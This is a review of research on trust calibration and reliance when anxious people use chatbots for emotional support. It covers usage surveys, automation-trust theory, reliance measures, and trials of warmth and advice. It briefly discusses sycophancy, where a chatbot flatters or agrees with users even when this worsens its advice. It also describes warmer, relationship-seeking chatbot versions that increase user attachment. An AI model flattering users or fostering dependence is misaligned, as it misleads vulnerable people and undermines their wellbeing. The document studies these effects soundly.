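# Trust calibration and anxious users' reliance on chatbots for emotional support

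## Trust, reliance and emotional support from chatbots

Trust calibration is the degree to which a person's trust in a machine matches what the machine can do. The idea comes from research on automation, in which psychologists and engineers studied why pilots, ships' crews and plant operators sometimes rely too much on machines and sometimes refuse their help. Researchers have since applied it to chatbots built on large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to produce conversation. People use these chatbots for homework and emails, but also bring them worries, quarrels and low moods. A large survey of English pupils found this more common among those with more symptoms of anxiety and depression. A theory developed for machines such as autopilots may not explain this behaviour.

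### What people ask for, and from which products

Emotional support from a chatbot covers several activities, and a chatbot may do one well and another badly. Some people vent about a bad day and want to feel heard. Some want comfort, or personal advice about a partner, a parent or a boss. Others ask for a coping exercise, such as slow breathing or a way to question an anxious thought, and a few turn to a chatbot in a crisis, including when they are thinking of suicide. *Privacy assurances and professional-boundary warnings in generative AI mental health chatbots* notes that students also ask whether and how to seek professional help.

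Advice seems to be the most common request. Stamatis, Kruzan and colleagues (2026), in *Support-Seeking After Market Withdrawal of a Purpose-Built AI Well-Being Tool (Ash)*, surveyed 393 adults in the United Kingdom who had lost access to Ash, an app for everyday emotional difficulties, when its maker withdrew it in January 2026. The 157 who used general-purpose AI for support could name up to three main uses: 77.1% named advice or problem-solving, 54.8% venting and 36.9% coping tools. Researchers know much less about crises. Heo, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts*, asked 58 people with clinically significant depression or anxiety whether they would consider turning to a chatbot, because nobody knew how many such people would.

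The products fall into three groups. General assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Claude do almost any task with text, and emotional support is one of many uses. Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI offer a character for ongoing friendship or romance. Purpose-built mental health apps are designed to give psychological support. Early ones, such as Woebot and Wysa, mostly followed decision trees written by their designers, while newer ones, such as Ash and Therabot, generate their replies with language models. Stamatis and colleagues propose that, at a minimum, the makers of a purpose-built generative app should train the underlying model further for mental health concerns, add safeguards specific to mental health and test them before release, and reward the model in training for health outcomes and clinical appropriateness, not only for keeping users engaged or satisfied.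 This definition is usable, but most of the paper's authors worked for the company that makes Ash, so it also describes their own product.

People who turn to chatbots for emotional support mostly use general assistants. In *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues (2026) surveyed Belgians who already used chatbots this way. Among 73 psychology students, 95.9% used ChatGPT and 26% used My AI, Snapchat's built-in assistant. Among 276 members of the public, 86.6% used ChatGPT, while seven people named Replika and two named Character.AI. Many of the public volunteers came through newspaper articles, LinkedIn and lectures, which are poor ways to reach devoted users of companion apps, so the true share of those apps may well be higher. But the gap is wide, and it means the typical user is getting support from a product that nobody designed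 or validated for that purpose.

### How common it is

One in ten US adults reported using chatbots for emotional support in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026), a survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026. Among adults under 30, the share was one in five, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). The Next Web (2026) gives Pew's figure for companionship as 4%. Emotional support and companionship are both much less common uses than searching for information (42%) and work tasks (38% of employed adults), according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026).

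A survey of younger people produced a similar figure. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2025 survey of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21. In it, 19.2% said they had gone to a chatbot for advice when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed, compared with 13.1% in the team's previous survey, which used slightly different wording. Of those users, 42.8% did so at least monthly, 5.8% did so daily or almost daily, and 63.3% had told no one about it.

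Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues (2026), in *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents*, found a much lower rate in England, where only 2.7% of 24,132 pupils had used general-purpose AI for mental health support in the past year. The pupils' mean age was 14 and they answered in the first half of 2025, which may partly explain the low figure. The wording of the question probably also lowered it. Most researchers ask people what they use AI for and list mental health among the uses, whereas the English team asked pupils where they had gone for mental health support and listed AI among the sources. A teenager who complained to ChatGPT about a friend might count that as a mental health use of AI but not think of it as going there for mental health support.

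The estimate depends just as much on who is sampled. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* cites a survey of 499 US adults with self-reported mental health conditions, in which 48.7% used language models for help. In *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support*, Bodner, Lim and colleagues (2026) found reports ranging from 3% to 70% of AI users and estimated roughly 27%, but warned that the sources do not share a definition. That is a share of AI users, so it isn't comparable with Pew's share of all adults. A share of people also differs from a share of conversations, because many people use chatbots for support but most do so only now and then. Bernaerts and colleagues cite an analysis of about a million ChatGPT conversations from 2024 and 2025 in which relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9%.

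People who use AI for emotional support tend to have worse mental health than those who don't. Among the English pupils, each one-standard-deviation increase in a combined anxiety and depression score was associated with 46% higher odds of using AI for support, after adjusting for loneliness, bullying, self-harm and other differences. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reports a study in *Cyberpsychology, Behavior, and Social Networking* which found that nearly a third of adults who used generative AI turned to it for such support, rising to almost half among those in severe distress.

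McBain and colleagues found that young people who had talked to a physician about their mental health in the past six months had 89% higher odds of having used a chatbot for advice. The researchers did not ask about diagnoses, so the higher odds may partly reflect that those who saw a physician were more unwell.

These findings are all correlations from one-time surveys. Anxious people may seek out chatbots, heavy use may make some people more anxious, or a third factor, such as a breakup or a long waiting list, may cause both. Adjusting for loneliness removes one such rival explanation but does not show whether the anxiety or the chatbot use came first.

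### Four things that go by the name of anxiety

The scale that the English pupils filled in combines symptoms of anxiety and depression into one score. That is reasonable in a survey of 24,000 people, but "anxiety" covers conditions that give people different reasons to use a chatbot.

Most short questionnaires measure general anxiety symptoms: hard-to-stop worry about many things, restlessness, tension and poor sleep. Social anxiety is fear of other people's judgement. A listener that cannot gossip or look bored would appeal to someone with this fear. In the Belgian survey, 46.6% of the students gave as a reason that they found it easier to talk to a chatbot than to a real person. We would expect this from socially anxious people, but also from anyone with something embarrassing to discuss.

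Psychologists use the term "attachment anxiety" for a lasting pattern in close relationships in which a person fears that partners or friends will leave and repeatedly looks for proof that they will not. It is not a diagnosis, and a person can have a lot of it without worrying much about anything else.

Health anxiety is the fear of having or getting a serious illness, and it often goes with checking the body and looking up symptoms. Panic is a sudden surge of fear with a racing heart, short breath or dizziness, which people can easily mistake for a medical emergency. The two overlap, and in both the person may want an answer to a factual question (is this my heart?) more than sympathy. The University of Florida's *Turning to AI for health answers may signal anxiety, depression* (2026) describes a study of nearly 100,000 young adults, in which those who asked AI health questions had 52% greater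 odds of screening positive for anxiety. A positive screen does not establish that a person fears illness, and people who feel ill have good reason both to ask questions and to worry.

So a finding about one of these conditions cannot be assumed to hold for the others, and a null result on a general scale may hide an effect in one group.

### Trust, reliance, misuse and disuse

The standard vocabulary for describing reliance on machines comes from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review that brought together research on trust between people and trust in machines. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help achieve one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Vulnerability is essential because someone who does not depend on the agent for anything has no reason to trust it. A person who tells a chatbot about a frightening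 thought, and cannot tell whether the reply is sound, meets this definition.

Reliance is the behaviour of using a system or acting on what it produces. Lee and See distinguish it from trust using an older model by the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances permit. Circumstances often interfere. An operator who trusts a machine may have no time to switch it on, or may judge that doing so takes more effort than it saves. Trust therefore guides reliance but doesn't fully determine it, so neither can be inferred directly from the other.

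Former users of Ash relied on general-purpose AI for support even though few of them rated it highly, which shows how much reliance and trust can differ. Of the 157 respondents, 78.3% said they chose it for instant access and 73.9% for its cost, while only 18.5% said it felt more helpful than the alternatives. These figures should be read with some caution because just 5.3% of the people invited took part. Those who did had used Ash more than the rest and may have been inclined to rate its replacements lower.

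Reliance can go wrong through misuse or disuse. In Lee and See's account, people misuse automation when they rely on it inappropriately because they have unintentionally violated an assumption on which its good performance depends. Their example is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. Disuse is the opposite failure, in which people reject a capable machine. For example, operators in some paper mills refused to use automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

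Misuse and disuse can both occur when people turn to chatbots for emotional support. Someone who lets a chatbot decide whether chest pain is panic, when a doctor is within reach, risks misuse. Someone who dismisses a useful, well-explained breathing exercise because a machine wrote it is an example of disuse. Distinguishing either from sensible behaviour requires knowing the chatbot's reliability, meaning how often it provides that particular kind of support well by a stated standard. That standard cannot be how much the user likes the chatbot. In the survey by McBain and colleagues, 91.7% of the young users found the advice somewhat or very helpful, but the researchers caution that this may reflect sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its advice worse.

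### Why heavy use is not the same as over-reliance

Over-reliance means relying on a system more than its reliability justifies, or for something an available alternative does better. It doesn't depend on how much time someone spends using the system. A night-shift worker who vents to a chatbot for half an hour every morning, when all their friends are asleep, may not be over-relying on it. A person is over-relying on it if they ask a single question about stopping a medicine and act on a wrong answer without calling the pharmacist.

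Surveys mostly measure how much time people spend using chatbots for support. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* surveyed US adults aged 18 to 49 from a commercial online panel. About a third of respondents used AI tools more than once a week for mental health concerns, and 5.5% were heavy users who regularly spent hours doing so. The heavy users rated AI support nearly as favourably as human counselling. They might trust AI too much, or they might be comparing it fairly with the counselling they had been able to get. Which is true depends on what they discussed, how good the replies were and who else they could have talked to.

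People differ in what support they have besides chatbots. Among the young users in the McBain survey, Black respondents had more than five times the odds of white respondents of asking for advice at least monthly, though this estimate rests on few people and is very imprecise (95% interval 1.4 to 20.7). The researchers suggest that professional services may be harder for Black respondents to reach or less responsive to their needs. For some people, the alternative to a chatbot is no support. After Ash disappeared, 26% of its former users gave "no support at all" as their main source. Most users have other support, however. Of the 662 English pupils who used AI for support, 92.1% also had another source.

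Frequency of use does matter in some cases. In *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, about one in four AI users reported seeking human counselling less, which is a loss if the chatbot meets their needs less well than a counsellor would. Frequency also matters in reassurance seeking, the habit of repeatedly asking for confirmation that a feared thing is not true, which brings brief relief but tends to keep the anxiety going. Even if every answer is accurate, the twentieth request may still do harm, because the person needs help to stop asking.

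One explanation for over-reliance, from automation research, is that people's trust does not match what the machine can do. Researchers describe this mismatch in terms of calibration, resolution and specificity. For it to explain why people with elevated anxiety rely on chatbots for support that is unreliable in places, several things must hold in sequence. Chatbots must be better at some kinds of support than at others, users must be able to observe the difference, their trust must change with what they observe, and their behaviour must follow their trust. A break at any of these points can lead to the same continued reliance, but the remedies differ. A warning might correct trust that is too high, but it does little for someone who never trusted the chatbot much and has nobody else to ask. Matching anxious users' reliance to the chatbot's reliability therefore requires finding out where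 the sequence breaks for them and what would have to change.

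## How calibration, resolution and specificity are defined and measured

Lee and See use the terms calibration, resolution and specificity to describe how well a person's trust matches a machine's capabilities. Trust can be mismatched in several partly independent ways, so a chatbot user may have about the right amount of trust overall and still trust the chatbot far too much with one kind of question. Researchers still use these terms. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), a critical review of research on programmers' trust in AI tools, restates them with little change.

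### Calibration, resolution and two kinds of specificity

Lee and See explain calibration with a graph that has the machine's capability on the horizontal axis and the person's trust on the vertical axis. A person is well calibrated when their trust equals the machine's capability, which places them on the diagonal. Trust that exceeds capability is overtrust, which lies above the diagonal and may lead to misuse, while trust that falls short is distrust, which lies below it and may lead to disuse. A person who thinks a nearly perfect machine is fairly good therefore distrusts it in this sense, even if they aren't suspicious of it.

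Resolution is how precisely a person's trust separates different levels of capability. It is poor when a large range of capability corresponds to a small range of trust, for example when someone moderately trusts both an excellent machine and a bad one. On the graph, that person's trust is a nearly flat line that crosses the diagonal at one point, so they are calibrated for only that level of capability.

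Specificity is how far trust attaches to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. Functional specificity is high when a person's trust in each function reflects how well the machine performs that function, and low when it reflects the capability of the system as a whole. A user with high functional specificity might trust a chatbot to explain slow breathing but not to judge whether a friend is in danger. Temporal specificity is how closely trust follows changes in capability over time and across circumstances. It is high when trust follows capability from moment to moment, and low when trust follows only long-term changes. If a chatbot gave worse advice late in long conversations, a user with high temporal specificity would trust it less as the conversation went on.

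People can hold separate levels of trust for different functions, at least in some settings. In the process-control experiments that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. But *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023), a review of 96 experimental papers, describes a study in which one inaccurate system led people to check similar but independent systems more often and trust them less. According to Lee and See, such differences arise because functional specificity depends on what information people see and what they are trying to do. An operator can watch each controller separately, but a chatbot answers every kind of question in the same window and in much the same style, which probably makes it harder to keep separate levels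 of trust.

### What trust rests on and how it forms

Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information that can support trust. Performance is what the machine does, including its record and how predictable it is. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the person is using it as they intended. A user might trust a chatbot because its last five suggestions helped, because they believe it learned from psychology textbooks, or because an app store describes it as a mental health companion.

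Purpose is an awkward basis for trust in machines. Between people it corresponds to benevolence, the belief that the other person means well, but automation has no intentions of its own. It embodies its designers' intentions, however, and Lee and See note that people may attribute motives to a machine as it takes on human traits such as speech. Trust based on purpose can also form before any experience with the machine. In one experiment they cite, operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose began with a high level of faith in it.

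People also infer one kind of information from another. Someone who has seen good results may conclude that the method is sound, and someone who knows what a tool is for may expect it to do that job well. Trust tends to be stable when it rests on several of these kinds of information, but can be volatile when it rests on only one.

The same information can affect trust through three processes. In the analytic process, a person reasons about likely outcomes from evidence, such as how often the chatbot has been wrong. In the analogical process, they judge it by its category, its reputation or a rule of thumb, for example that a chatbot that sounds like a therapist probably knows what therapists know. In the affective process, they respond emotionally when their expectations are met or violated. Lee and See regard trust as ultimately an affective response, and they argue that feelings influence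 analysis more than the reverse. To produce appropriate trust, information therefore has to be accurate and also suit the way people form trust.

This complicates measurement because two users may give the same trust rating for different reasons, so different evidence would change their minds. A record of errors might sway someone who trusts a chatbot for its performance but do little for someone who trusts it because it seems kind. Many questionnaires separate the three bases of trust, but Wischnewski and colleagues found that few researchers analyze them separately. In two studies that did, the effects of participants' emotions and of attempts to repair trust differed across the bases.

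### The loop between trust and experience

In Lee and See's model, a person's beliefs about a machine affect their trust in it, which affects whether they intend to rely on it and then whether they do. When they rely on the machine, they see some of how well it performs, and this changes their beliefs. Perceived risk, workload and self-confidence also affect whether they intend to rely on it.

Mistaken levels of trust can persist because people learn about a machine largely by relying on it. Someone who distrusts a system doesn't use it, and so never sees evidence that would raise their trust. Someone who trusts it highly may check it less often and miss occasional faults, so their trust keeps growing. Two people who start with slightly different levels of trust can therefore end up with one using the system constantly and the other never using it.

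How strongly this happens depends on what people can see without relying on the system. Lee and See contrast automation that points out possible targets, which a person can check against the raw data, with automation that controls a pump, which a person can judge only by letting it run. Chatbots fall between these cases. People can read a chatbot's advice without following it, but they usually have to follow it to learn how it turns out, and sometimes they can't tell even after following it.

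The loop also takes time. Lee and See report that a first-order differential equation can describe how trust changes after a fault. They give it in words, and its simplest form would be:

dT/dt = (R − T) / τ

Here T is trust, R is the machine's reliability, and τ is the time constant, which sets how quickly trust adjusts to reliability. If reliability drops from 0.9 to 0.5, trust starts at 0.9, and τ is five conversations, trust would fall to about 0.65 after five conversations and 0.55 after ten. A longer time constant means lower temporal specificity. In the original experiments, a time-series model of this kind accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in operators' reliance, but those operators could see how their plant was running. For a chatbot user, R would have to be the reliability that the user perceives. If the user can't tell bad advice from good, trust can settle at the wrong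 level however quickly it adjusts.

### Putting numbers on the match

Lee and See offer no formula for calibration or resolution. One possible way to turn their definitions into numbers is to express trust and reliability for each function on a scale from 0 to 1, and then calculate:

Bias = the mean of (trust − reliability) across functions

Resolution = the slope of the best-fitting straight line when trust is plotted against reliability

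A bias of zero means trust is right on average, and a positive bias means overtrust on average. A slope of 1 means trust rises as much as reliability does, and a slope of 0 means trust doesn't rise with reliability.

In the invented example below, a chatbot has four functions with reliabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2. The last column shows how much each user overtrusts the weakest function.

| | Explaining a breathing exercise | Wording a hard message | Relationship advice | Judging a crisis | Bias | Slope | Overtrust in crisis judgement |
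|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | | | |
| Ana's trust | 0.575 | 0.575 | 0.575 | 0.575 | 0 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Ben's trust | 0.65 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.45 | −0.01 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Cleo's trust | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Dev's trust | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.72 | 0.60 |

Ana trusts every function equally, at the chatbot's average reliability. Her bias is therefore zero, but she overtrusts its crisis judgement by 0.375 and undertrusts its breathing exercises by almost as much. Ben has almost no bias and ranks the functions correctly, but he understates the differences between them, so his slope is only 0.29. Cleo's trust is 0.1 too high for every function. This is the largest bias in the table, so she would rank as the worst calibrated of the four on average bias alone, even though her resolution is perfect and her error about crises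 is the smallest.

Dev's case shows how functional specificity differs from resolution. His trust varies between functions at least as sharply as Ben's does, but he trusts the chatbot most where it is least capable. He might do this if the chatbot sounded warmest and most certain on the subjects it handled worst. So trusting functions separately is not enough to make trust follow capability. Conversely, someone could give each of several chatbots a single overall level of trust that perfectly matched its average reliability. That person would have perfect resolution across chatbots but no functional specificity.

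The two ideas overlap when a researcher compares functions within a single chatbot, as in the table. A user who trusts every function equally, like Ana, then has a slope of zero, so a positive slope requires at least some functional specificity.

Whether poor resolution does any harm depends on how people turn trust into action. Suppose people rely on a function whenever their trust in it is at least 0.5. Ben and Cleo would then rely on the chatbot for everything except crises, as a perfectly calibrated user would, while Ana would rely on it for everything. If the stakes are higher and the cut-off is two-thirds, Cleo and a perfectly calibrated user would rely on the chatbot only for breathing exercises and hard messages. Ben would rely on it for nothing and lose those two useful functions.

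The example also shows the limits of the usual ways of measuring calibration. Wischnewski and colleagues found three such methods. Most commonly, researchers compare average trust in a more reliable system with average trust in a less reliable one, and treat higher trust in the better system as calibration. This can show that people tell the two apart, but people might still overtrust both. Others calculate the correlation between trust and capability. A correlation measures how closely points follow a straight line, whatever its slope, so Ben and Cleo would both score above 0.99 despite their different errors.

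Trust sensitivity, one of the measures in this second group, is close to the slope used here. It measures how much trust changes when actual reliability changes. Its inventors warned that higher sensitivity isn't always better. A user with a slope of 2 would overreact to every difference in reliability.

The third approach compares people's behaviour with the best behaviour in the circumstances, and 18 of the 96 papers used it. In one, participants searched images for dangerous vehicles and could hand some of the images to an automated aid. The researchers worked out the ideal number to hand over from the aid's reliability and counted anything above it as overtrust. But Wischnewski and colleagues point out that a person might hand over more images simply to save effort.

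### How researchers measure reliance

According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), trust calibration and appropriate reliance are different concepts, but researchers measure both in largely the same way, by varying how trustworthy a system is and recording how much people rely on it. Such a test cannot show whether people relied on the system because they trusted it.

Measuring reliance itself is easier when people make a clear decision. Most experiments borrow a design from research on human advice, which *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes as the judge-advisor framework. A person, the judge, receives advice from an AI system, the advisor, and decides what to do with it. The simplest measure is how often the final decision matches the advice. This overstates reliance because people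 would sometimes have made the same decision without the advice.

To get round this, researchers ask for an answer before showing the advice. The switch fraction is then the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes their answer to match the AI's. For numerical answers there is a finer measure:

Weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

The weight of advice is 0 if the person ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it completely. Suppose someone puts the chance that a friend is angry with them at 80%, a chatbot suggests 20%, and they settle on 35%. They have moved 45 of the 60 points towards the chatbot's estimate, so the weight of advice is 0.75.

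Researchers also need to record the initial judgement to tell whether relying on the AI made the person's decision worse. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) assumes that people can make their own prediction and that they consult the AI's before deciding. Researchers can then compare the result with what the person or the AI would have achieved alone, and with the best possible combination of the two.

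None of these measures shows whether the reliance was appropriate, because judging that requires knowing whether the advice was right. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that tried to measure appropriate reliance and describe two rates that about half of the studies used. Relative AI reliance is how often people switched to the right answer when they were initially wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people kept their own answer when they were initially right and the AI was wrong.

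Two people can have the same switch fraction but score differently on these rates. Suppose two people each disagree with an AI on 20 yes-or-no questions, and the AI is right on ten of them. One person switches to five of the AI's right answers and five of its wrong ones. The other switches to all ten right answers and none of the wrong ones. Both have a switch fraction of 0.5, but the first scores 0.5 on each rate and the second scores 1.

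An overall score can also hide a failure to tell right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the AI was wrong, participants overrode it about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%). The effect of explanations on whether participants followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, so there is no sign that explanations helped them tell the two apart.

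Most of these measures do not work partway through an emotional conversation. A person who writes to a chatbot about a quarrel has usually not recorded an initial answer, and there may be no single moment when they accept or reject advice. Ibrahim and colleagues add that a chatbot can influence how someone frames a problem over many messages, and that a user may accept one part of a reply and reject another. They suggest tracking how much people adopt from turn to turn, and planting errors in controlled studies to see whether people check. These methods could capture some of what the older measures miss, but researchers have little experience with them. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 studies mainly used lay people or crowd workers, and most tasks had fixed right answers, such as classifying images or predicting incomes.

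Asking people how much they rely on a system is simpler than watching what they do, but it's a poor substitute. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between participants' answers to a trust and reliance questionnaire and how often they followed the AI's recommendations, which means the questionnaire accounted for only 18% of the variation in behaviour.

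### Why trust ratings and success rates share no natural scale

The four-function example put trust and reliability on the same scale, which is its least realistic feature. Reliability is a success rate. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire, on which people might rate their agreement with a statement from 1 to 7. If someone answers 5, a researcher could divide by 7 and get 0.71, or rescale the answers so that 1 becomes 0 and 7 becomes 1, and get 0.67. If the chatbot does well 69% of the time, the same answer counts as slight overtrust under the first method and slight distrust under the second. Wischnewski and colleagues conclude that nobody can compare trust and capability directly, because they lie on different underlying scales.

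This problem arose in a chatbot built to monitor calibration during conversations. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, gave the system running estimates of its own trustworthiness and the user's trust, both from 0 to 1, and had it step in when the gap between them grew too large. They set the starting estimate of trustworthiness at 0.925, the underlying model's score on a general knowledge test. The starting estimates of trust came from a questionnaire and averaged 0.658. All 15 sessions were therefore in "under-trust" before the first message, although the participants had reported a fairly positive intention to trust the chatbot.

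The size of the gap was also hard to interpret. Ding and colleagues set the strictest limit for legal tasks, which they considered the riskiest, so that the system would intervene most readily there. But it intervened least often on those tasks, because their gaps were smaller. The estimate of trustworthiness also depended on an observer's judgements, so it did not directly measure the quality of the answers. This was a small test of a prototype, but more participants would not remove its central difficulty.

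Even if the rating scale is arbitrary, a researcher could see that Ben ranks the four functions correctly, Dev ranks them backwards and Ana doesn't distinguish them, because stretching or shifting everyone's ratings changes the bias and the slope but not the order. The researcher couldn't tell Ben from Cleo, though, since a different conversion of the ratings would turn one into the other. Seeing the order also requires a separate rating for each function. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) notes that much research still measures trust as one global self-report, and with only one number per person, no user's ratings would distinguish the functions, just as Ana's don't. Switching questionnaires between products wouldn't help much either, because *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026) points out that most tools for measuring trust depend on context.

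Another option is to ask users how many out of ten answers of this kind they think would be good. Their estimate is in the same units as reliability, so the two can be compared directly. However, this question measures only a belief and leaves out the emotional side of trust. A user may expect only six good answers in ten and still feel safe confiding in the chatbot. The question is probably still worth asking in studies of over-reliance, alongside a conventional trust scale.

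Measuring reliance as a rate doesn't solve the problem, even though it puts behaviour and reliability in the same units. Suppose a chatbot is right 70% of the time on some question, and a person is right 60% of the time alone and can't tell which answers are right. They do best by following the chatbot every time, not 70% of the time. If the person is right 80% of the time alone, they do best by never following it. Ideal trust rises steadily with reliability, but ideal reliance jumps from never to always when the chatbot becomes more reliable than the best alternative. Ideal reliance also depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is, which this example leaves out.

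For emotional support, the success rate is also hard to establish. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that personal and moral advice may have no single objectively correct answer. One response is to judge individual functions by standards experts can agree on, which is easier for explaining a breathing exercise than for advising someone to leave a partner. Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging outcomes instead of answers. They define reliance on a chatbot as appropriate if the person achieves the desired outcome and as over-reliance if they don't.

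This applies even to conversations with no right answer, but it makes the classification of reliance depend partly on luck. Someone may follow excellent advice about apologising to a friend and lose the friend anyway. Averaging over many people would reduce that problem, but timing is harder to deal with. Ibrahim and colleagues say that the outcomes of advice may need to be measured days or weeks later, and for reassurance seeking the delay could reverse the result. A person who asks a chatbot whether a headache means a tumour wants to feel calmer, and may well feel calmer a minute later. If the relief leads them to ask again every evening for a month, a researcher who measured anxiety at the end of the month could classify the same reliance as over-reliance.

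## How reliable chatbots are at different kinds of emotional support

A chatbot's reliability depends on what counts as good emotional support, which researchers judge by four main standards. The first is whether the person feels better straight after the conversation. The second is whether they are doing better weeks later, which researchers measure with questionnaires on loneliness, depression, anxiety or general well-being. The third is clinical: whether trained professionals would approve of the reply, regardless of whether the user liked it. The fourth is whether the chatbot recognises danger in a crisis and directs the person to suitable help.

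### Different verdicts on the same conversations

A single trial can show how far these standards diverge. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 UK residents talk for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, which was then one of the most widely used language models. Most participants discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to one of eight versions of the chatbot, which differed in how strongly their instructions stressed safety, whether they pushed for concrete actions, and whether they had personal information about the user. A ninth group chatted about hobbies. About 95% of participants came back two to three weeks later.

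The chatbot did well by the clinical standard. The team trained a separate model on professionals' ratings to filter out harmful advice before anyone saw it, then manually reviewed the messages it caught. They judged 0.09% of the chatbot's messages potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one such message.

Straight after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem with the chatbot scored slightly lower on well-being than people who had chatted about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, the groups did not differ measurably. Yet 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem reported following the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group, who had received suggestions about hobbies. Even among people who rated their problem as very severe, 62% followed the advice. Those who followed it felt better afterwards than those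 who didn't, but this was equally true of the suggestions about hobbies. People who are ready to make changes may simply be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

In the trial, a chatbot's advice on a problem did no more for well-being than a chat with it about hobbies. Everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so the results don't establish whether its advice is better than a friend's or none at all. Participants also came from a general sample and had only one conversation each, so the results are weak evidence about people in serious distress or people who return every night.

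The right standard depends on why the person turned to the chatbot. Someone trying to get through a bad night may reasonably care only about feeling better now, while a person deciding whether to leave a partner needs advice that still looks sound in a month.

### Comfort

Chatbots are good at making people feel better for a while. The most detailed evidence comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. To vary a chatbot's warmth by fixed amounts, they trained a steering vector, a set of numbers that they added to a language model's internal activations while it generated its replies. Adding the vector made the model joke, express emotion and show a personal interest in the user, behavior the researchers call relationship-seeking. Subtracting it made the model formal and distant. They produced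 five versions of Llama-3.1-70B this way and randomly assigned each of 2,028 UK adults to one of them. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either personal matters or UK politics.

People who talked to the warmer versions felt better after a conversation than people who talked to the colder ones, by 2.53 percentage points on the mood scale, but this difference shrank over the month. By the end, warmth had made no detectable difference to emotional health (a combined score for depression, anxiety and general well-being) or social health (a combined score for loneliness and social connection). The estimated difference in emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05, which rules out all but a very small average effect in either direction.

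Participants also became more attached to the warmer versions. They reported more sadness when conversations ended, by about six points out of 100, and a stronger intention to seek AI companionship in future. They did not find these versions more helpful.

Discussing personal matters for a month led to slightly worse emotional health than discussing politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. The personal conversations probably didn't do harm. Compared with participants in a parallel study who had talked to the chatbot only once, the politics group had improved over the month and the personal group had stayed about the same. The researchers did not randomise people between the two studies, so this comparison is weaker, but it suggests that the personal conversations mainly took up time that could have gone to something better.

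Seeking comfort from a chatbot would be more harmful if it replaced time with other people. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that blocked 625 active ChatGPT users in the United States from using AI assistants, half of them for two weeks and the rest for a single day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations in the two-week group relative to the one-day group, and the two-week group met more people in person, though their emotional state did not measurably change. Some described asking friends or colleagues things they would otherwise have asked the AI. But 84.4% of participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and only 3.2% of their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection, so emotional support was mostly not what had raised their loneliness.

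*Living with AI Companions* (2026) studies companionship directly but gives weaker evidence about causes. It surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart, and found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, partly because it was associated with less human contact. Only 439 of the 1,182 original participants answered the second survey. The analysis corrected for this dropout statistically, but people whose social lives were getting worse for other reasons may also have relied on their companions more.

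### Personal advice and sycophancy

Chatbots' individual replies about everyday problems compare well with advice from strangers online. For *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) collected the top-rated comment, another highly rated comment, and replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5 for each of 50 posts from a Reddit forum on self-discipline. People who give advice in their work, such as teachers, fitness coaches and counsellors, ranked the replies without knowing where each came from. They placed both models above the top-rated comments, and by a wider margin when they considered long-term benefit.

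This is a success, since the comparison was with the best advice from a large community. But the raters were only predicting benefits, and nobody followed the advice. Self-discipline is also easier to advise on than a quarrel in one respect, because there is usually no second person whose version of events the chatbot hasn't heard.

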